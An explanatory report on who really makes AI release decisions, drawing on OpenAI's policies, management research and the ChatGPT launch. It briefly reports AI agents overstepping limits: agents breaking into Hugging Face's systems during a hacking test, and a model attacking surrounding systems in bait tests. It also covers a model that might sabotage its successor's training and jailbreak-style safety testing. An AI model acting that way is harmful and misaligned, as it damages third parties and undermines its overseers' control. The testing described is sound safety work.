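# Senior attention and delegation in AI release decisions

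## What is a release decision, and who takes it?

A release decision is a choice about whether, when, to whom and in what form to make an AI system available. Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, face this choice with every new model (the trained program inside an AI system) and with each new feature, cheaper variant or revision of a model already in use. The pace has risen. OpenAI writes in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for testing and releasing its most capable models, that it can develop and deploy better models more often than ever.

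OpenAI wrote those rules with "severe harm" in mind, by which it means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The chief executive or the board of directors often makes the formal decision on releases that could bear on harm of that size. But a release consists of many smaller choices, spread over months, and researchers, product managers, safety staff and lawyers make a good number of them before any executive looks at the release.

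### One model, from training to later updates

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A finer division makes it easier to see who decides what. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful example because the company published something about nearly every step. The word "usually" in the following paragraphs is a real qualification, because companies divide the work differently and disclose only part of how they do it.

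During training, researchers usually decide when a run starts and stops and which version of the model goes forward. Executives get involved over cost or when something goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skill. Astra was not involved, but according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it hardened its training systems, and delayed a larger run for future versions until 28 August.

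Staff then put the model to work inside the company, often well before any outsider can try it. This is internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list the tasks that matter most: AI research, engineering, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. What the company decides here is which employees may use the model, and for what. Research and security managers probably settle most of this, but outsiders know little about it. Companies often widen outside access in steps, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* could not establish whether they do the same indoors; *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats access for the whole company as one possibility. The risk does not wait for release, since a model that helps to build its successor could, if its aims had gone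 wrong, tamper with the successor's code or training data. SB 53, a Californian law on the most capable models, accordingly requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to file quarterly summaries. (Company documents often use "deploy" for internal use as well as for release, which can mislead a reader who takes the two words as synonyms.)

Safety staff, sometimes with outside experts, test the model before release and ideally during training too. They judge it against the company's frontier safety policy, its published rules for testing its most capable models and deciding whether to proceed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had such a policy in December 2025. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a planned deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

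The tests measure how dangerous the model's abilities are and whether its safeguards hold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The company concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of the two danger thresholds in its policy. To check the safeguards, testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking. It refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set bait to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none.

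A refusal rate of 91.5% leaves 8.5% of requests unrefused, and other layers of protection, such as automatic monitoring, will catch some of those. The residual risk is the danger that remains after all the layers. Somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable. This judgment is the go/no-go decision, the part of a release decision that settles whether the release may happen at all. A safety review body, an internal group that examines the safety evidence and approves or advises on a release, usually gives its view first, while lawyers check the release against the company's legal duties. At OpenAI the group only advises. The chief executive "or a person designated by them" accepts the residual risk and makes the go/no-go decision, and the board may reverse it. These arrangements come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules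 after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way.

After a "go", companies commonly give the model to a limited group first, and product managers and safety staff usually work out between them who is in that group and when to expand it. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. In 2019, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites this as an early instance of staged release.

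The form of a release can matter as much as its date. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that a gradual release gives the developer more time to notice problems, and that a model running on the developer's own servers is easy to update or withdraw while few customers depend on it. The developer loses that advantage once other people have the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

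General release makes a system available to the public or to all customers. By then, product and marketing staff make most of the remaining choices (the hour, the price, the wording of the announcement), and an executive often presents the launch. OpenAI announced Astra's release on 3 September in its *Safety overview* (2026) and called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

Decisions continue after that. OpenAI logs changes to Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model (OpenAI, 2026). On 22 September it added material on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added material on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. With each change, someone has to decide whether the earlier safety review still covers the product. OpenAI's policy sends doubtful cases to its safety review body, but that body can rule only on cases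 that reach it. The engineers and product managers who make a change are usually the first to know that it may need review.

### Whether and when

A release decision settles both whether to release a model and when. OpenAI dealt with both questions about Astra at nearly the same moment. On timing, a spokesperson said on 1 September that the release had slipped by some weeks, first because of the pause after the Hugging Face break-in and then because the company took extra time over safety (Fortune, 2026). On the same day OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, which is a "go", and said that the model would be available soon. Its own testers were still carrying out a new round of attacks. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the date drove the judgement, but an invented case shows how a date can.

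Suppose a company called Larch has built an AI assistant for factory engineers. On 2 March a product manager proposes 14 April as the release date, because a trade fair opens that day. Marketing announces the date and the sales team promises it to two customers. Nobody has yet considered whether the assistant is safe to release, and the safety review is scheduled for 13 April. On 9 April a tester finds that in 3 of 200 trials the assistant explains how to disable the guard on a cutting machine. He cannot tell whether these are isolated failures or signs of a wider problem, and finding out would take three weeks.

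With no date announced, a three-week delay would do Larch little harm, and anyone who wanted to release sooner would have to argue that the finding was harmless. Once the date is public, the tester has to argue that the finding is serious and find someone who can move the date, who would then have to explain the delay to two customers. Anyone who wants to go ahead can do nothing. Larch still holds its review on 13 April, but the people in the room are now asking whether the finding is bad enough to cancel the release, when they should be asking whether the assistant is safe enough to release. If they answer "We don't know yet", the release goes ahead, though the same answer to the proper question would have stopped it. The product manager only meant to catch a trade fair, but has more or less decided whether the assistant is released.

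A company can also make stopping the default, so that going ahead needs a justification. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The proposal covers training, not release, and OpenAI says it is building towards fully worked-out safety arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

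### Formal and real authority

Larch's chief executive kept formal authority, the recognised right to decide, throughout. The product manager had a large share of the real authority, meaning effective control over what the company decides. Real authority often lies with whoever has the information. At Larch, the product manager knew about the fair and the promises to customers, and the tester knew about the three bad trials. The chief executive knew about none of these until somebody told her.

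Telling her would have been escalation, which means passing a decision or concern up to someone with more authority. People with formal authority get the chance to use it mainly through escalation, but that depends on people lower down, who must first judge that the matter is worth a superior's time. They may judge wrongly or have their own reasons to keep quiet.

OpenAI's policy allows the chief executive to openly delegate the go/no-go decision to someone else, so everyone can know who has the right to make it. At Larch, by contrast, the decision moved without anyone delegating it, because a date was on a poster.

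### Four tests of senior scrutiny

Senior leaders are the chief executive, the other top executives and the board of directors. It is easy to claim that they "oversaw" a release and hard to say what the claim amounts to, so a stricter standard helps. A release has had senior scrutiny if at least one senior leader

1. knew of the decision beforehand,
2. saw the safety evidence,
3. had the time and the power to change the outcome, and
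4. left a record of the reasons.

Each test excludes something that could be mistaken for scrutiny. A board that learns of a launch from the newspapers fails the first test, even if it asks sharp questions afterwards. An executive who receives a slide marked "safety: approved" has seen someone else's conclusion. To pass the second test at Larch, she would need to see the 3 trials in 200 and learn that nobody knew their cause. The third test requires both time and power, so it excludes a chief executive who gets the full results at ten o'clock on the night before a launch, as well as an adviser who has three weeks but no vote.

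The fourth test matters because, without a record, nobody can later tell whether a leader weighed and accepted a risk or overlooked it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, promises to document why OpenAI considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. Documenting these reasons does not by itself show who in the company judged the risks acceptable.

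The later sections apply these four tests to each case. The public record sometimes leaves a test unanswered, which does not count as failing it. For Astra, OpenAI published its reasons and many of its test results two days before the release, but it attributed nearly every decision to "we" and named no person or committee as having taken one.

### Attention and caution

All four tests concern attention, and a leader can pass them all and still be reckless. Suppose Larch's chief executive hears of the finding on 10 April. She reads the transcripts, questions the tester for an hour, and writes in a memo that Larch will go ahead because a competitor launches next week and the chance of an injury seems small. The finding has had full senior scrutiny, but the assistant still goes out with an unexplained fault. Larch could also be cautious without any senior scrutiny, if an engineer quietly dropped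 the assistant from the launch list and no executive ever heard why.

The two problems call for different remedies. If leaders did not know about a danger, a rule that they must be shown the evidence may change what happens. That rule changes nothing if they knew and pressed on, so someone else, such as a board or a regulator, must be able to overrule them. Where the chief executive is the one most in a hurry to release, more attention from the top may even make a release less safe.

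## Why do leaders leave release decisions to others?

Examining every release properly would take a lot of a chief executive's time. Larch's chief executive never heard about the three bad trials, but if she had asked to hear about everything of that kind, she would have had time for little else. Economists and management scholars studied this problem long before AI companies existed, but they mostly had ordinary firms in mind, so their findings need to be applied to AI releases with some care.

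### Information uses up attention

Herbert Simon gave the best-known account of the problem in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). He argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so the more information there is, the scarcer attention becomes. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the main passages, including one in which Simon says that most of the cost of information falls on the reader. He had urged his friends to calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

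Sending a leader more documents may therefore leave her no better informed. Larch's safety team can email her the transcripts of all 200 trials in a minute, but she would need a day to read them. Simon's remedy was an intermediary unit that "listens and thinks more than it speaks". A safety review body can do this job for a release by reading all the test results and sending the leader a page or two, though she then depends on its judgment about what to leave out.

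Simon may have had too much confidence in how well organisations gather information and make decisions. Understanding Society's *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019) finds one of his books surprisingly positive about both, and argues that the record of Boeing, the drug company Purdue Pharma and America's Federal Emergency Management Agency shows this confidence is misplaced. Simon did know the value of slowing down. His father had taught him never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman, and the same rule would keep many executives from approving a release in a launch meeting.

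### A chief executive's week

In *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), Harvard professors Porter and Nohria measured how much attention a chief executive has to give. They followed 27 chief executives for 13 weeks each. The companies were mostly public and had average yearly revenue of $13.1 billion. Each executive's assistant recorded what the boss was doing in 15-minute blocks, day and night, and regularly checked the record with the boss. This produced nearly 60,000 hours of data.

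The executives worked 62.5 hours a week on average and attended about 37 meetings. The categories in this table overlap, and the hours are calculated from the averages.

| Use of working time | Share | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| In meetings | 72% | 45 |
| Advancing the executive's own agenda | 43% | 27 |
| Reacting to events | 36% | 22.5 |
| Alone | 28% | 17.5 |
| Alone for two hours or more at a stretch | 5% | 3 |
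| With the board of directors | 5% | 3 |

The most relevant figure for release decisions is probably the three hours a week that leaders spend alone in long stretches. Carefully reading the safety evidence on one advanced model could take all three hours.

Inside the company, the executives mostly saw senior managers. Of their time with people there, 46% included at least one direct subordinate, and 32% was with a wider group of about a hundred senior managers. They spent about 14% with lower-level managers and about 6% with rank-and-file employees, the group Larch's tester belongs to. Porter and Nohria warn that chief executives can end up in a "bubble", cut off from what their workers see.

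They add that a chief executive cannot make or even ratify most of a company's decisions, and can overturn only a limited number of those that subordinates bring for approval. An executive who cancels a launch that 50 people have worked on loses goodwill that she may need next month. So even a leader who has read the evidence may save her objections for a more important decision.

All 27 executives had attended a Harvard workshop for newly appointed chief executives of large companies. The founder of an AI company may well follow its research far more closely than they would. The executives' use of time also varied widely, with the share spent on their own agenda ranging from 14% to 80% and time with the board from 6 hours a quarter to 165. The study gives a fair idea of how little time chief executives have, but not of how the heads of OpenAI or Anthropic use theirs.

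### How an issue reaches the top

Two equally busy leaders may notice quite different things. To explain why, Ocasio (1997) argues in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* that people act on the issues they are attending to, and that these issues depend more on their situation than on their personalities. A company creates those situations through its rules, meetings and division of work. He therefore concludes that understanding what a company does requires looking at how it distributes its decision-makers' attention.

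Ocasio pays particular attention to what he calls channels, the meetings, reports and procedures through which issues reach people. A meeting's place, length, timing and agenda all affect what the people in it think about. For example, a committee that meets in a factory is likely to think more about manufacturing than one that meets at headquarters. If Larch makes safety the last item of a launch meeting, the people there will see three bad trials as a launch problem. They might have seen a problem with cutting machines if they had met in the test laboratory a month earlier.

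He also borrows from psychology a distinction between controlled and automatic attention. A new driver thinks about every change of gear, while an experienced one changes gear without noticing. Approving software updates probably works similarly. By the hundredth update, an executive relies on familiar signs, such as the right form and the usual names. This saves her a lot of effort for other things, but it fails when an unusual update arrives on the usual form.

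By the time a proposal reaches senior leaders, people below them have also decided what kind of proposal it is. Ocasio draws on Joseph Bower's 1970 study of investment decisions in a large American company, where managers at each stage defined the situation differently and attended to different issues. At Larch, the product manager's proposal was about a trade fair, and nothing in it would have prompted the chief executive to ask about machine guards.

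There is less direct evidence for this theory than its influence might suggest. Ocasio relies partly on experiments in which people in parks and car parks littered less where they saw a single piece of litter on clean ground than where they saw none, apparently because the single piece reminded them of the rule against littering. This supports the claim that situations steer attention, but the experiments did not study decisions with stakes as high as a billion-dollar launch. Ocasio also says that his model is not a full theory of how firms behave.

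### A model of who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model of how someone can keep the right to decide and still lose control of the decision. In the model, a leader with formal authority and a subordinate, called "staff" here, can choose one of at least three projects, or none. At Larch, the projects might be to release the assistant now, release it to ten customers, or release it after another month of tests.

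The projects look identical until somebody investigates. Each project's value to the leader usually differs from its value to staff, who may care about their careers or about how much work it involves. Some projects are so bad that neither side would pick a project at random. An investigation reveals either what every project is worth or nothing. It succeeds with probability E for the leader and e for staff.

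There are then three possible outcomes:

- With probability E, the leader is informed and picks the project she likes best.
- With probability (1 − E) × e, she is uninformed but staff are informed. They recommend the project they like best, and she approves it.
- With probability (1 − E) × (1 − e), neither is informed and they choose no project.

In the second case staff have real authority. Suppose staff are well informed, with e = 0.9, and the leader is busy, with E = 0.2. Staff then have real authority with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the leader finds time to raise E to 0.6, that probability halves to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, although her formal authority hasn't changed.

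In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed leader acts sensibly when she approves what staff recommend. If her own favourite project would be worth B to her, the staff's favourite is worth αB on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how well the staff's choice suits her. As long as αB is positive, approving is better than doing nothing. They get this result by assuming, for most of the paper, that the staff's favourite never leaves the leader worse off than no project at all. That assumption is reasonable for many business decisions, but it is a strong one for releasing a powerful AI model.

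The same number α affects how hard the leader investigates. If she investigates successfully, she gets B. If she doesn't, she can still expect αeB, because her staff may come up with a good option. Knowing for herself therefore gains her (1 − αe)B. With e = 0.9 and α = 0.9, that is 0.19B. With α = 0.3, it is 0.73B, nearly four times as much. A leader who trusts her staff has much less reason to read the evidence, and not reading it is usually the right choice.

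Urgency also pushes leaders to leave decisions to others. Aghion and Tirole consider a leader who can start investigating only once staff have made a proposal, and each day she investigates delays the product. The sooner a rival product will make this one obsolete, the less she investigates before approving. They also suggest, without proving it, that staff might delay a proposal she would dislike to leave her less time to overrule it, although a late proposal could also make her suspicious.

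### The price of close supervision

So far e has stayed at 0.9 however closely the leader looks. Aghion and Tirole think it would fall if she looked more closely. Staff investigate partly because they may get their own way, which happens only if the leader is uninformed. The more often she decides for herself, the less often their work affects the decision, and the less of it they do.

How far effort (e) falls depends on the case. As an illustration, if e were proportional to (1 − E), raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 would halve e, from 0.9 to 0.45.

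| | Leader decides | Staff have real authority | Nobody is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.2, e = 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| E = 0.6, e = 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| E = 0.6, e = 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

In the last row, the leader controls more decisions than in the first, but the chance that nobody knows enough to choose is nearly three times as high. Leaving aside the time she spends, the first row is worth (0.20 + 0.72α)B to her and the last row (0.60 + 0.18α)B. She therefore does better with the looser supervision of the first row if α is above about 0.74, and with the closer supervision of the last row if α is below that.

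Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run firm gives its managers more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because a visibly overloaded manager can credibly promise not to interfere. If she promised to play golf instead of supervising, nobody would believe that she would stay away when something interesting came up.

Supervision discourages staff from thinking when the leader takes over a choice they have worked on. Where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, closer checking improves behaviour without this effect. An executive can therefore check that her staff ran every required safety test without discouraging them from thinking about the results.

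Safety testers may also not respond as the model assumes. Someone who has found a fault may work harder if she expects the chief executive to read about it. Aghion and Tirole call their predictions realistic but say that only more thorough studies could settle the matter. But Porter and Nohria, drawing on their work with executives, similarly observe that a chief executive who spends too much time on direct decisions comes across as a micromanager and wears down employees' initiative.

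### What the leader does not hear

Staff often know something early on that would make the leader's own investigation easier, such as which tests to look at. Aghion and Tirole model when staff would tell her. Staff gain b if they get their own way, and βb on average if the leader becomes informed and picks her favourite, where β measures how far her choice suits them. Telling her makes her more likely to decide. Staff gain by telling her only if β is greater than e, the probability that they are informed themselves. The better informed staff are, the less reason they have to share what they know. If e is 0.9, her choices would have to give them more than 90% of what their own would.

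Information can also be lost without anyone hiding it. Suppose Larch's tester writes, "3 failures in 200; I can't tell whether they are isolated; finding out would take three weeks." His manager's weekly report has "a 1.5% failure rate on machine-guard questions, under investigation". The launch summary has "98.5% pass rate, one item open", and the chief executive's slide has "safety: on track". Each writer has shortened the previous version without writing anything plainly false. The number stayed in until the slide because it is short, but the tester's uncertainty, which was the important part, was already missing from the weekly report.

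Disagreement disappears in the same way. If three members of a safety review body want to release and two object, the minutes may read "the committee recommends release", just as they would after a unanimous vote. Engineers' warnings about NASA's space shuttles got lost on the way up to senior managers. A unit that absorbs more than it passes on, as Simon describes, has to leave things out, and doubts and objections are the easiest things to cut unless somebody insists that they go up with the recommendation.

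### Harm to people outside the company

The model includes only what the leader and staff gain or lose. Suppose releasing Larch's assistant now is worth 10 to the company but does 50 worth of harm to people outside it, such as injuries, while waiting a month is worth 8 and harms nobody. Leader and staff both prefer to release now, so their interests agree perfectly and α is 1. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.6, or to 1, doesn't change the decision, because a fully informed leader would choose the same project.

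A low α can even benefit outsiders. A safety tester who worries about factory workers more than his chief executive does will recommend projects that she finds too cautious. In the model, this gives her a reason to supervise him more closely, but the workers would be better off if she were too busy to do so.

Aghion and Tirole mention harm to outsiders only briefly, when discussing liability law. If the law made Larch pay half of the harm it causes, releasing now would be worth 10 − 25 = −15 to the company, and an informed leader would wait. Her attention would then protect outsiders, because she would bear part of their losses. Aghion and Tirole also report a growing view among legal specialists that directors should be more liable when they are responsible for fewer activities, because they can then control each one better. That seems fair, but such a rule could also reward a leader for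 taking on more than she can watch.

### The case for delegation

Leaving release decisions to others is often right. The people who trained and tested a model usually know far more about it than an executive could learn in an afternoon, and a leader who overrules them on a hunch will often make a worse decision. Staff who are responsible for a decision also have more reason to find out whether it is a good one. If the safety staff are more cautious than the chief executive, delegating to them may well make releases safer.

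Leaders also delegate because release decisions would otherwise pile up waiting for them. Suppose Larch grows until it makes 40 release decisions a month, counting every update, and its chief executive needs four hours to examine each one. Those reviews would take 160 hours a month, almost 60% of the average executive's working time in Porter and Nohria's study. The delays would also hurt customers, since some updates repair security flaws that can do harm while the update waits for approval.

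Most of the 40 releases would not deserve four hours anyway. The chief executive doesn't need to review a release that corrects a spelling mistake or adds a payment method. If she reviews all of them, she will probably review each one badly and get into the habit of approving, so she may be more likely to miss a dangerous update among 40 than if she saw it on its own.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a leader should delegate decisions that matter little to her and a lot to staff, decisions on which she trusts them, and decisions in areas where she has little experience. They note that companies have traditionally left purchasing and manufacturing to divisions, while headquarters kept long-term investment and anything that affects the whole firm's image or strategy. They also describe General Electric in the 1980s, where head office ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave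 them little attention. It was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where bonuses were harder to design because the products were new and uncertain. An AI company that followed this example would let staff run the parts of a release that are easy to measure, such as cost and speed, and would reserve its leaders' time for safety.

### When the case for delegation fails

The argument for delegation relies on staff having a good record, but a good record is weak evidence about rare events. If each release carried a 2% chance of a serious accident, a team would still have about a 13% chance of getting through 100 releases without one. After 100 successes, its leader would understandably conclude that she could stop checking.

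Large stakes change this calculation. A loss of $200 billion would count as severe harm under OpenAI's policy, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it has an expected cost of $200 million, which is worth far more than four hours of anyone's time. The model's central assumption also fails here, because the project that staff like best may leave the leader, and everyone else, much worse off than no project. Aghion and Tirole note in passing that a leader in this position can still use her formal authority, even if she knows nothing about the projects, by refusing to approve any until staff show her evidence that rules out the disastrous one.

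Delegation is safer when a leader can undo what staff have done. Aghion and Tirole describe a case where staff start a project without approval and the leader can stop it later, at some loss. She stops it only if letting it run would lose more, so she lets smaller mistakes stand. This arrangement suits a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it. Published weights can't be recalled, so a leader's review is useful only before release.

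Leaders can delegate routine releases and have the rest escalated to them, but somebody has to tell the two apart. Suppose Larch makes 500 release decisions a year, of which five are dangerous. Staff escalate four of the five, along with 5% of the harmless ones, so the chief executive examines about 29 cases and misses one dangerous release a year. If staff instead escalated all five dangerous releases and 20% of the harmless ones, she would examine about 104 cases. At four hours each, these would take roughly an eighth of her working year. That is a lot of time, but a company that really believed one of the five could cause a disaster ought to be willing to spend it.

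Delegating with escalation only works if staff can recognise that a dangerous release might be dangerous, which is hardest when the system is new. Aghion and Tirole's advice to delegate where the leader lacks experience is weakest for new kinds of system, because the staff may lack experience too. They may fully understand how the system works and still have little idea what millions of people will do with it. However low a company sets its threshold for escalation, it can still miss a release that everyone has underrated, as OpenAI underrated ChatGPT in 2022.

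## What did OpenAI's leaders and board know before ChatGPT was released?

OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and within five days it had a million users. Sam Altman, the chief executive, knew about the release beforehand and had argued for it. Two people then on the board have since testified that the board did not know. Much of the evidence comes from people recalling events months or years later, some of them in a lawsuit. They disagree on several points, including who made the decision to release ChatGPT.

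### What the leaders had said about AI

In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The same year he met Elon Musk and a group of researchers to plan what became OpenAI. According to *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (Yao, 2023), they wanted to stop large technology companies from keeping AI to themselves by giving everyone free access to the research. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that its main duty was to humanity. It also worried that the last stage of building AGI (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) could become a race that left no time for safety precautions.

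Altman seems to have feared both the technology itself and the prospect of a few companies hoarding it. The first fear is a reason to hold the technology back and test it, but the second is a reason to give the public early access, so releasing ChatGPT quickly did not plainly contradict what he had said. No one at OpenAI thought ChatGPT was superhuman, either. "It couldn't even do arithmetic," the researcher Liam Fedus recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024).

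### Who decided

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 tool that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team liked its conversational format and built something similar on GPT-3.5, a language model that outside developers could already use in their own software. They considered a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, but John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for a general one.

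Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes in February 2023 that before ChatGPT's release, "None of us were that enamored by it." According to the Forbes passage reprinted in Willison (2025), Altman and others shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. They revived it in November, after those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and while image generators such as Stable Diffusion were drawing attention to AI.

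Some staff still wanted to wait. OpenAI was already developing GPT-4, a much more capable model, and could have built the chatbot on that. Facebook had also just withdrawn Galactica, a bot that made up research. Others worried that a competitor would release a chatbot first. Fedus and another researcher, Christina Kim, told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote, and that he and Altman both pushed for an early release because they thought it important to give people access to AI quickly. In mid-November, Schulman made the final decision to launch on November 30.

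Other accounts describe the executives as more involved. According to The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, Altman pushed for the launch despite staff concerns about readiness, to beat competitors and see how people used the tool. The investment firm a16z credits Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, with overseeing the release. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on the company's podcast in 2025 that there was "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch at all.

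Most of these accounts can be reconciled. Schulman knew the model well and wanted to release it. Altman could presumably have stopped him, but he wanted the same thing. Schulman therefore had a good deal of real authority while Altman kept the formal authority, and because they agreed, whose view would have prevailed was never tested. Chen's recollection is harder to reconcile with the others. Either the decision was less final than Fedus and Kim remember, or somebody reopened it at the last moment.

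### Two weeks of testing

The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent the two weeks preparing. Kim told The Verge that much of the system was ready but that it had not been tested for security weaknesses, so the team concentrated on red teaming, or trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. About 50 friends and relatives of the team had tried a prototype, and Fedus recalled that roughly a tenth of them used it every day.

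For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people involved, three months after the release. Jan Leike, who led the team working to make AI do what its users want, said that everybody at OpenAI had tried to break the model, as had outside groups. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that the tests found unwanted answers, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also gave. The company already considered GPT-3.5 safe enough, so she and her colleagues did not see ChatGPT as a completely new risk.

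Schulman said they would consider ChatGPT "good to go" if it was more factual and safer than the language models already on the market. Their "limited evaluations", as he called them, suggested that it was a bit better on both counts, and they went ahead.

This was a sensible test of the model's answers, but it left out how many answers the model would give. Suppose an older model gives one harmful answer in 10,000 and a new one gives one in 20,000. The new model is twice as safe by Schulman's standard, but if it answers a hundred times as many questions, it gives fifty times as many harmful answers. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT's technical abilities barely differed from those of earlier models and that the main difference was that it was easier to access and use. So OpenAI was mainly changing how many people would use the technology, which comparing the two models' answers could not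 measure.

In the team's defence, Leike made the fair point that the real safety problems of such systems are very hard to foresee before people use them. The team knew that users would find ways to trick ChatGPT into giving forbidden answers, and planned to watch for such tricks and fix them. More testing might have found some of them sooner, but tests in an office could not have shown everything that millions of users would try.

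### How many users the staff expected

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel gave another account of the launch in The Atlantic in November 2023. They interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. Willison (2023) reprints a passage from their article about a bet some employees made on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

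The Verge gives a slightly different account, in which staff guessed in a Slack poll. Most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000, and when somebody suggested a million, colleagues called it wildly optimistic. There may have been both a poll and a betting pool, or the person who suggested a million may never have bet on it. In both accounts, nearly everyone was off by a factor of at least ten.

They had reasons to guess low. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year, and hardly anyone had noticed. Earlier chatbots had mostly failed. Even Altman, announcing the launch in a Twitter thread, described ChatGPT as an early demo with many limitations, though he predicted that talking to computers would be "a big deal".

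Hao and Warzel also reported that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise that the launch had happened. This seems to conflict with Leike's memory of everybody at OpenAI trying to break the model. The two accounts may both be roughly true, since employees could have tested a prototype without learning when it would be released. But if some safety staff did not know about the launch even after it happened, they are unlikely to have had a chance to object to its date.

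### What the board knew

OpenAI was a non-profit with a company under it, and the non-profit's board was responsible for keeping both to the mission. Altman and Brockman sat on that board, so when former directors say that "the board" did not know, they must mean the board as a body, and in practice the directors who did not work at OpenAI.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who joined the board in 2021, said on a podcast in May 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (South China Morning Post, *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*). She had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and had left the board when he returned a few days later. Hetzner (2024) notes in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that her remarks could be put down to resentment, but adds that other people had made similar accusations.

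She repeated the claim under oath in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI came to trial. Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission, and his lawyers played Toner's recorded testimony to the jury. She had seen screenshots of ChatGPT on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed. The silence led her to believe that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". (Local News Matters (2026) has her making the complaint about "ChatGPT-4", which looks like a slip, since Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* also has her talking about the launch of ChatGPT.)

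Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, told the same court that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about ChatGPT's release, which happened "without any semblance of board communication". This was the first concern about Altman she raised internally. Robertson and colleagues report that she was complaining about the lack of advance notice, which fits her words much better than the account in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). That article places her remark in the period when OpenAI was preparing the release, which would mean that the directors knew about it in time to object.

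Zilis is not a neutral witness, as she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But she considered Altman a friend while she was on the board, and she sent him a kind message when her former colleagues fired him. She and Toner agree on this point, though they had different reasons to resent or protect Altman.

### OpenAI's reply

Altman has disputed Toner's account only in general terms. "I disagree with her recollection of events," he said at a United Nations conference in 2024, but he declined to go through it line by line, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit*. When Musk's lawyer asked him at the trial whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so," DW reported. In neither answer did he claim to have told the board about ChatGPT.

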